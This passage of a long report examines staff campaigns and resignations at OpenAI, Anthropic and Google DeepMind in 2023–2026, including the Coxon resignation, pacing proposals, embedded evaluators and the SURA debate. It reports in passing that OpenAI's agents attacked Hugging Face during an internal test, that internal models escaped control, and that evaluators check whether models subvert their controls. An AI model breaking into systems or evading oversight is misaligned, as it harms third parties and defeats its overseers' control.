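Sutskever and two independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats to two newcomers whom observers considered friendlier to investors. The employees got what they asked for, except that one of the old directors, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Altman was still chief executive three years later.

The signatories had not acted to make AI safer. They complained about the directors' competence, and objected that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". OpenAI had given a nonprofit board the final say so that somebody could put its mission ahead of profit. The directors may have used that power badly, and they explained themselves poorly. Still, in the clearest demonstration that staff can overrule the people in charge of an AI company, the staff weakened a check on the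 company while a good deal of their own money was at stake.

### OpenAI and Leading the Future

The next dispute at OpenAI concerned donations to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. This super PAC, Leading the Future, backs candidates for Congress who favour light regulation of AI. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave it $12.5 million in 2025, according to federal records cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

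Brockman said the money was his own, but some employees criticised the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, had told staff in a memo earlier in 2026 that OpenAI itself would not fund political committees. Lehane said the company wanted to control its own political spending.

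That did not settle the matter, and at a tense meeting in May employees pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's connection to the super PAC, one of them told the newsletter Transformer. It is unclear how many took part. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it, that it had never donated to a super PAC, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations".

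Some staff welcomed the statement, including Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, who said he disliked much of what he had heard about the group. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, pointed out that employees could now show the statement to congressional staff. This was a modest but useful gain, because it made the super PAC's positions harder to present as OpenAI's.

The statement also left out some of OpenAI's reported ties to the group. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane was among those who advised on setting it up. People in AI policy circles believed he had picked one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated nonprofit Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. He later wrote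 that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with the super PAC's leaders.

Both organisations denied that OpenAI had given any money. Leamer may have been counting Brockman's gift as the company's, which would fit the election records. But Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot easily check. OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted when the super PAC was starting and had no current role. If so, its statement may have been accurate about June 2026, but employees who had asked about the relationship would surely have wanted to know how it began.

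Brockman himself conceded ten days after the statement, in a Slack message to staff. He wrote that he felt terrible that the group kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only at the end of September, from the New York Times. Lovely (2026) credited the staff in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

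Brockman backed out of the second half of a pledge to the super PAC Leading the Future. The group had said that he and his wife would give $50 million in total, as Stan (2026) explains in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. It kept the first $25 million, and Brockman did not publicly renounce its aims or rule out giving again.

It is hard to say how much of this the staff caused. His message is good evidence that their discomfort mattered to him. But the super PAC had told the New York Times in February that the second payment would arrive by the end of March, so he had missed that date before the meeting in May. He may have had doubts for other reasons, or he may have heard earlier complaints. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in claiming a success.

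Staff complaints could be worth a lot even if they had only a small influence on Brockman's decision. Some of OpenAI's staff together promised the Guardrails Alliance a little over $200,000 in July, according to Stan, while Brockman withheld about $25 million from the other side. If complaining to him made that decision just one percentage point more likely, it kept an expected $250,000 from the other side and required only some awkward meetings.

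The effect on the elections was smaller than the sum suggests, because Leading the Future had other rich donors. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm had together given it $50 million. In late October, Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found that the group was spending millions to influence at least 48 races for Congress.

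Staff may have had more influence on OpenAI's own lobbying. Employees had been disappointed that the company supported an Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability. Within weeks, Transformer reports, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Build American AI then endorsed that bill too, and Leading the Future backed a New York safety law after spending millions against the legislator who sponsored it. Staff discontent was probably one of several reasons OpenAI changed course. Lehane also wanted similar state laws to become the model for a federal one.

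### A campaign that failed at Google DeepMind

In January 2026, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people. Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, discovered that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department and tried to stop the sales. He later published an account of the attempt. It gives only his side, and he deliberately says little about private conversations, but it is unusually detailed about a kind of effort that normally leaves no public record.

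Turner decided against a petition because Google had already ignored a large one on the subject. He thought losing a hundred ordinary engineers would not sway the company, but a handful of people it could not replace might persuade Pichai. The obvious candidate was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, who had publicly criticised the immigration authorities. Dean suggested that Turner email Pichai, Hassabis and the head of the cloud business. Turner did, and none of them replied.

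The campaign soon turned to a larger target, Google's negotiations with the Pentagon. In late February the Pentagon had told Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, or be labelled a risk to the military's supply chain. Turner wanted Google to insist on similar limits in its own deal. He posted an appeal on an internal channel, contacted colleagues who had reacted to it with a heart, and within a day or two had about 250 signatures on a petition. He addressed the petition to Dean, hoping to show that staff would support him if he took a stand.

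Turner made some progress in March, when Anthropic sued the government and he helped persuade Dean and other colleagues to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case. The New York Times reported that the Google employees' signatures added to some Pentagon officials' worries that Google might back out of a deal, as it had with Maven.

Turner then took holiday to write 25 pages of proposed rules for military contracts. They would have required human control over the use of force and barred using AI to profile people in bulk. Seven senior staff, appointed by the chief scientist, would have reviewed each deal and advised on it. Each year, the company would have had to tell its AI employees if executives had overruled any of that advice.

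Over lunch, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not pursue the idea. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment. More than 600 employees also signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work.

In late April, news organisations reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations, and Turner considers the wording unenforceable. Google's managers defended the deal as a responsible way to support national security on industry-standard terms. Turner resigned, and knew of only one other person who left over the deal. He reports no change in the sales to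 Homeland Security.

Turner blames senior people who had publicly pledged not to support autonomous weapons and then stayed. Their inaction may have mattered, but his campaign was also very hard to win. Google had lost a small contract when it gave way to staff over Maven. Refusing the Pentagon in 2026 could have exposed it to the punishment that Anthropic was facing. OpenAI had already announced a military deal, so the government had another supplier.

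He also explains in his account why he relied so heavily on one man. He argues that if several senior employees threaten to leave together, the company can offer large bonuses to a few of them, and the rest then lose confidence in one another and stay. OpenAI's staff avoided this problem in 2023 because hundreds of names were visible within a day and Microsoft promised everyone a job, an offer nobody made to Google's employees.

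### How strong is the record?

Rob Wiblin, who presents the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in November 2026 that pressure from journalists, campaigners and staff to hold AI companies to account has had "pretty remarkable" results for the modest effort involved. He thinks it works because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because executives fear that employees will decide they are working for "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire talent. He adds that events may move too fast for legislation, so the public will sometimes need a quicker way to object.

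AI companies do fear losing staff. That fear decided the fight over Altman, and it fits Greene's remark about the backlash, Brockman's apology and Amodei's advice to job candidates. But the four campaigns show that its effect depends heavily on who might leave and on what the company would lose by agreeing.

| Campaign | Share of staff who signed | What agreeing would cost the company | What remained in late 2026 |
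|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 5% | A small contract at first, then a chance at larger ones | Google never renewed the contract, but its weapons pledge is gone |
| Altman's return, 2023 | Over 90% | Very little, though several directors lost their seats | Altman is still chief executive |
| Leading the Future, 2026 | Unknown | A public statement, and none of its own money | Brockman has announced no further gift, and the super PAC is still spending |
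| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | About 0.3% | A major customer, and perhaps retaliation by the government | No binding limits |

Staff won when the company had little to lose by agreeing or when nearly all of them threatened to leave. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only four cases, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants a company to stop frontier development. A company would lose far more by stopping than Google did by giving up Maven, and a walkout on the scale threatened in November 2023 would need hundreds of people to act against their financial interests.

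A dispute at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 suggests that quick pressure can win at least a promise of changes. The company had privately circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only by proving to a single court that it posed an imminent risk. The draft would also have overridden several state safety laws. After it leaked and drew a weekend of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to rewrite the part on state laws, in a reply that Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. But Wiblin notes that the promised changes would not let states halt training, which he considers the most important point.

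Any list of such successes probably overstates how often staff campaigns work, because the press reports a company's retreat but usually not an unanswered email. Hardly anyone would know of Turner's campaign if he had not written about it. Nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, and Time reported that August that they had received no meaningful response. Google also fired about 50 people that spring after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel. Judging the success rate fairly would require a complete list of attempts, which nobody has.

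The number of victories also depends on when they are counted. Google's weapons pledge would have been included in 2019 but not in 2026, because Google had dropped it by then. Other apparent victories, such as a donation that was already late, might have happened anyway.

The effort is also easy to underestimate. Turner spent several months and some of his holiday on a campaign that ended with him unemployed. In the same article, Wiblin discusses OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI said there had been a serious breach of trust, but Wiblin suspects that the reasons it first gave were pretexts. Either way, OpenAI dismissed them even though it was afraid of losing safety staff. Employees who organise have limited legal protection, so anyone deciding whether to join them should consider the risk of losing their job.

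## Public resignations from AI companies

Google kept its Pentagon contract after Alexander Turner resigned. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew a much bigger response. Within a week, colleagues had publicly backed him, the heads of the largest American AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, and members of Congress were calling for investigations. But much of this was already under way when he quit, so working out what he caused takes some care.

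### What Coxon wrote and gave up

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he had resigned that day. Fortune (2026) gives the same date, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), published on Wednesday, puts the resignation on Tuesday and the posts "last night". Some reports, including SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), mistakenly give 9 September. The copy of his post on Harici, a Turkish news site, also carries that date, but he posted in the evening in the United States, when it was already Wednesday in Turkey.

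He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He added that many executives speak carefully to the press but admit their fear in private.

In the rest of the thread, translated into Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon explained why people with such beliefs carry on. In his view, many people at OpenAI have never taken the danger seriously. He said Anthropic's staff understand it well, but expect nobody else to act responsibly and conclude that they must get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He was more hopeful about coordination, because he thought warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American companies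 more feasible. Preventing a global race, he said, might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by asking researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. In an interview the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners eventually. He was predicting the effects of competition and gave no evidence of a specific breach.

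He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He therefore had no stake in the company's valuation, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic. He also said he was leaving the industry. His sacrifice was partial, because he kept his shares in OpenAI.

### The following two weeks

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that same Tuesday night that Coxon was correct, and added his own estimate of the danger. Axios counted three Anthropic researchers who had gone public by the next morning. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport says he found these replies more shocking than the resignation. Departing employees had made such claims before, he writes, but this time a senior current employee agreed.

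On Wednesday 9 September Coxon gave interviews, and his post passed 115 million views, rising above 150 million by Thursday. On Thursday Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. On Friday Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everybody. The Irish Times reported that Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the same week that AI companies needed to slow down.

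On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had been convinced by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and by the attack on Hugging Face. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, whereas current models are far more informative. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities and they spent that time on safety research.

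Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
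3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators "with employee-like access", as TheWrap reported. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the effort. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, because keeping a model off the market does nothing to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened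 during an internal test.

Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who agree on little else, responded by calling for investigations and regulation. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, called the outpouring a wake-up call and wanted Congress to set up an AI regulator. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China. Alberto reported these last two reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and concluded that the slowdown would probably not happen.

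By the second week, critics were asking whether Amodei should be the one to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and objected to letting the industry police itself. The leading company has an interest in everyone slowing down together. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to want somebody else to enforce it.

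OpenAI's 11-day training pause later that month was a response to a new incident, not a way of honouring Altman's promise.

Public concern rose during the same month. David Shor, a Democratic polling analyst, found that the importance voters gave to AI had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. In his polling, 64 per cent of voters said it was at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80 per cent expected widespread job losses within ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after pollsters reminded them of the risk from China. In another national poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

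Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted these figures in a round-up that also covers later events, such as a federal investigation of the AI companies. Shor's week of rapid growth may therefore have come after the week of the resignation. AI still ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues Shor measured, about level with crime. Most voters apparently agree with the worried researchers when polled, but consider other issues more important.

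### What became of the promise to admit evaluators

Anthropic began to keep its promise on 15 October, 33 days after making it. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

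The terms had been contentious. Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic had recently become more open. Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, needs permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold none of the company's shares. But Anthropic still chooses them, which some experts see as a threat to their independence.

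OpenAI did not name its embedded assessors until 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

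Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is less than Altman promised. Each assessor gets access for a defined project, whereas an employee could follow a suspicion from one system to another. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI presented the scheme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and AI companies, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge, though he is glad the pilot exists and thinks the four assessors are good choices.

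Politics may have mattered more than Altman's promise by then. California had sued OpenAI that week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would mean the public didn't have to rely on either company's goodwill. Anthropic has kept most of its promise so far, and OpenAI perhaps half. Both arrangements are too new to show whether outsiders can catch a serious problem.

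### How much did Coxon cause?

The companies had reasons to slow down before Coxon resigned. According to PBS, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and both companies said that summer that they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an open letter, signed by employees in July, that asked for control over the pace of development. METR published its investigation of the attack on 26 August, and Anthropic promised on 31 August to say more about coordinated pacing. Altman wrote on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so those discussions presumably began before the resignation.

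Coxon told reporters that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had gradually increased his fears until something "snapped". The same incidents would have continued to alarm everyone else even if he had stayed in his job.

His resignation probably had its largest effect on what people were willing to say under their own names. Hubinger answered him directly within hours, and others followed within days. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. "It's just public-facing now." He gave colleagues who already held these views an occasion to speak, and by speaking early he made it easier for them. Connor Leahy, of the campaign group ControlAI, called the change "a bit of a dam break" and said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist.

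The evidence that he influenced the companies is weaker. Amodei's two reasons do not include the resignation, although a chief executive might not want to admit that a departing employee had influenced him. The essay would probably have appeared anyway, but without the outcry Altman might have felt less need to match its main promise the same day. The resignation may therefore have helped bring about OpenAI's evaluators, but only through two other people's decisions, and the incidents and the White House Accord are also plausible causes.

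Coxon's resignation may have got politicians in Congress to pay attention sooner, while the Hugging Face attack gave them something to investigate. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, had arranged to meet one representative in Washington that autumn, but about six came and asked basic questions, such as how much time was left. Mowshowitz treats the resignation as the tipping point for this kind of interest. But at a Senate hearing on rogue AI, the senators all knew details of the attack, according to an observer he quotes, and Hawley brought a slide about it. It is easier to hold a hearing about one company's AI agents breaking into another company's computers than about a researcher's fears.

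### An earlier warning from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team of safety researchers at Anthropic, had left the company seven months earlier, on 9 February 2026, with a similar message and far less effect. In his public letter he wrote that the world was "in peril" and that his team constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). He named bioterrorism among his concerns. The letter had about a million views, according to a count that Red Sky Alliance reposted, but no company is known to have changed a policy because of it.

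Coxon's post had about 150 times as many views as Sharma's, for several plausible reasons. Sharma wrote five months before the Hugging Face attack, when a warning about loss of control still sounded speculative to most people, and he gave little detail about what Anthropic had done wrong. Coxon said that people at the company privately feared extinction, which readers could check, and some of those people immediately confirmed it.

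Their jobs may also have mattered, since readers expect a safety researcher to worry about safety, whereas Coxon had spent three years making models more capable. Luck surely played a part. As Lichtenberg wrote in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Coxon was repeating a warning that others had already given, and nobody can test whether the September post would spread again under the same conditions.

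### How Daniel Kokotajlo changed OpenAI's exit terms

The resignation with the most traceable result is older and concerned a much narrower question. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He told the New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose them all.

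Kokotajlo mentioned his refusal on an online forum, and on 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents with his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released most former employees from the agreements and said it would drop the terms from its standard exit papers.

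Kokotajlo did not achieve this alone. Piper obtained the documents, and OpenAI was already under strain because two leaders of its safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had announced their departures that week. But the link between cause and effect is unusually clear, because Kokotajlo objected to one set of terms and OpenAI withdrew them within days of the public learning about them. The company also gave up little by making the change, much as it has with the concessions that staff campaigns have won.

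It may also have helped later critics. Coxon accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly while he still held shares in the company. Under the old terms, he might have had to choose between criticising it and keeping them. Kokotajlo has since become a prominent forecaster of AI risk and was a witness at the Senate hearing.

### David Robinson and Robert O'Callahan

Not everyone who left after Coxon did so for the same reasons. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, the same week the company dismissed three safety researchers. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes at length, he conceded that quitting in protest had become "something of a cliché".

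Robinson was less concerned than Coxon with extinction and more concerned with ordinary professional standards. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone built much more capable systems.

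Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". Mowshowitz agreed with both demands but thought they would be inadequate for superintelligence, because methods from aviation depend on engineers understanding the machine. OpenAI has shown no public sign yet of adopting Robinson's proposals, but they are specific enough for an outsider to check in a year by looking at whom the company has hired.

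Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team at Google DeepMind was developing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He said he had enjoyed the job and loved his colleagues, and he made no demand of Google in his short statement. A person can resign to stop contributing to something, and by that standard O'Callahan succeeded on the day he left, whether or not Google replaces him.

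### What made some resignations more effective

| Person | Company and date | Personal cost | What he wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Risked about $1.7 million, but kept it | Freedom to criticise the company | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | His job | No particular change | Press coverage |
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Unvested shares and a career in AI | Coordination, perhaps a temporary pause | Colleagues spoke out, and executives soon endorsed pacing |
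| Robinson | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | A senior job | Outside safety experts and new science | Praise from an OpenAI colleague |
| O'Callahan | Google, autumn 2026 | A job he enjoyed | To stop speeding up AI | No known change at Google |

Timing seems to have mattered most for Coxon. He resigned less than two weeks after METR's investigation came out, when his colleagues were already anxious and journalists had a recent incident to connect with his warning. An employee can wait for such a moment, but that means doing the work for months longer, and the moment may never come. Robinson also had good timing, but he knew that a resignation over safety was no longer surprising by then.

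Personal sacrifice made the warnings more believable, but it was not enough to make them effective. It mainly helped to counter the suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to advertise a powerful product. Mowshowitz adds that companies wanting such advertising would be unlikely to discourage their current staff from discussing the danger, as he says they do. O'Callahan gave up a job he loved without any visible effect on Google, while Kokotajlo changed a policy and ended up losing no shares.

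Each person's credibility depended on what they were in a position to know. Robinson could speak with authority about safety reports because he had overseen them. Coxon could describe what people at two companies believed, but he had no special knowledge of whether those beliefs were true. When Hubinger confirmed the description, readers learned that the fear was sincere, but they still had no proof that AI was likely to kill them.

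A clear demand helped most when a company could easily meet it. The obvious way for OpenAI to end the embarrassment over Kokotajlo's objection was to drop the terms. Coxon asked for far more. He had said a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, but the companies responded only with evaluators and a promise to pace themselves. Someone planning to resign over the direction of AI could reasonably add a smaller request that a company might grant within a month, such as letting its evaluators interview staff in private.

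## The dispute over whether worried staff should leave

Jacob Coxon believed his employer was gambling with everyone's lives, and he resigned. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputed the view that researchers who share this belief should resign too, in a post called "Against SURA". The debate continued into December. Alexander and his critics all take the danger seriously, and he wants a global pause, but they disagree about what worried people should do while there isn't one.

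### SURA, Plan A and Plan C

SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander coined it for the view that worried people, companies and countries should stop now and say why, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which makes three demands of those who take alignment seriously. (Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend for it.)

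- Companies should stop, even if they expect their rivals to carry on.
- Employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to keep racing.

The second demand makes no exception for safety researchers. If every worried employee complied, the companies would lose most of the people trying to make their models safe.

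Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, he defends a version in which China and the United States track all AI chips. Inspectors would visit chip factories and data centres, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either country stop them from running. Neither country would have to trust the other, because neither could break the deal.

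Such a pause may be technically practical. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of a research group, argues that governments could sustain one for a decade or more by halting production of chips capable of training frontier models. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, so governments would have few places to control. But the United States and China would have to want a pause, and Alexander doubts they will.

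Plan C is his name for everything short of a global pause. In the version he hopes for, companies that take alignment seriously get ahead and use their lead for safety research. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it in four steps:

1. The careful companies race to widen their lead over the less careful ones.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies pause together. There may be only one of them.
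3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking compliance, while Plan C needs companies whose staff care about alignment. If those staff leave, the careful companies may lose both their lead and the people most likely to insist on the pause in step two. Alexander expects Plan A to fail, so he thinks a large share of the good outcomes depends on Plan C. He supports working for Plan A while preparing for Plan C, and believes SURA sacrifices Plan C and makes even Plan A less likely.

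An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that Plan A has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would always prevent catastrophe, and that Plan C would prevent it 40 per cent of the time if Plan A failed. The total chance of avoiding catastrophe is 20 per cent plus 40 per cent of the remaining 80, or 52 per cent. If mass departures raised the chance of Plan A to 25 per cent but cut Plan C's success rate to 30 per cent, the total would fall to 47.5 per cent. The departures would raise the total only if Plan C's success rate stayed above 36 per cent.

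The answer changes for someone who thinks Plan C is nearly hopeless. If Plan C starts with only a 5 per cent chance of success, the total chance of success is 24 per cent. Raising Plan A's chance to 25 per cent would then be worthwhile even if it ruined Plan C completely.

The careful companies may have very little time, which is a good reason to be pessimistic about Plan C. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a year or two will be enough for researchers to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* An American company that paused at the last moment would therefore have around half a year for safety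 research, and less if a reckless American rival was close behind.

### Whether departures damage Plan C

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may never happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. Alexander's case for Plan C could be such a reason, but only if it applies to the person's particular job. An engineer who makes chatbots faster can't justify staying by the good an alignment researcher might do.

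Mowshowitz agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but it doesn't follow that each person should work on both. Some people can campaign for a pause while others study alignment. He also concedes that an extreme form of SURA could harm Plan C, and Plan C would clearly suffer if every worried employee left at once. But a few more departures might help it, for instance by leading the remaining staff and managers to take the danger more seriously.

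Mowshowitz thinks leaving loudly "obviously works". In *The Curve Bends You*, his report on an October conference, he credits the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and related events with alarming staff, getting companies to speak up and alerting the public and Washington. But he doesn't separate the resignation's effect from the attack's. Further departures may have less effect now that resigning over safety is no longer surprising.

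### A pause that can end

Alexander had earlier criticised people for confusing different kinds of pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models at the same time. The opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused, as if the supporter had proposed a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops without waiting for its rivals.

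In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) says that Alexander unfairly attacks a weak version of unilateral pauses in "Against SURA" and admits this deep into the post. SURA includes no plan for what happens if others keep racing, but a company could easily have one.

In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It chooses what to stop, so that the pause suits its existing teams and disrupts other work as little as possible. It then offers to work with other companies and countries on a shared definition of what to pause. Its capability researchers keep their jobs and move to alignment or product work. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

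Irving's plan answers much of Alexander's worry about companies, since a company that pauses would keep its alignment researchers and lose only part of its lead. The plan is less helpful to someone considering resignation, because a researcher who resigns can't count on getting her job back if nobody follows her, whereas a company can restart a training run after two months. Employees could still demand the plan, which is much easier for managers to accept than closing the company.

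Alexander's side might reply that a company should promise to pause only if its rivals do. Such a promise looks easier to obtain because the company gives up nothing until its rivals agree. Irving doubts this. To keep the promise, managers would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had stopped or were about to, work out what those rivals expected in turn, and act on their conclusions. He says companies don't tend to act on that kind of evidence. A plain pause would only require them to stop their own work, which they can see and control.

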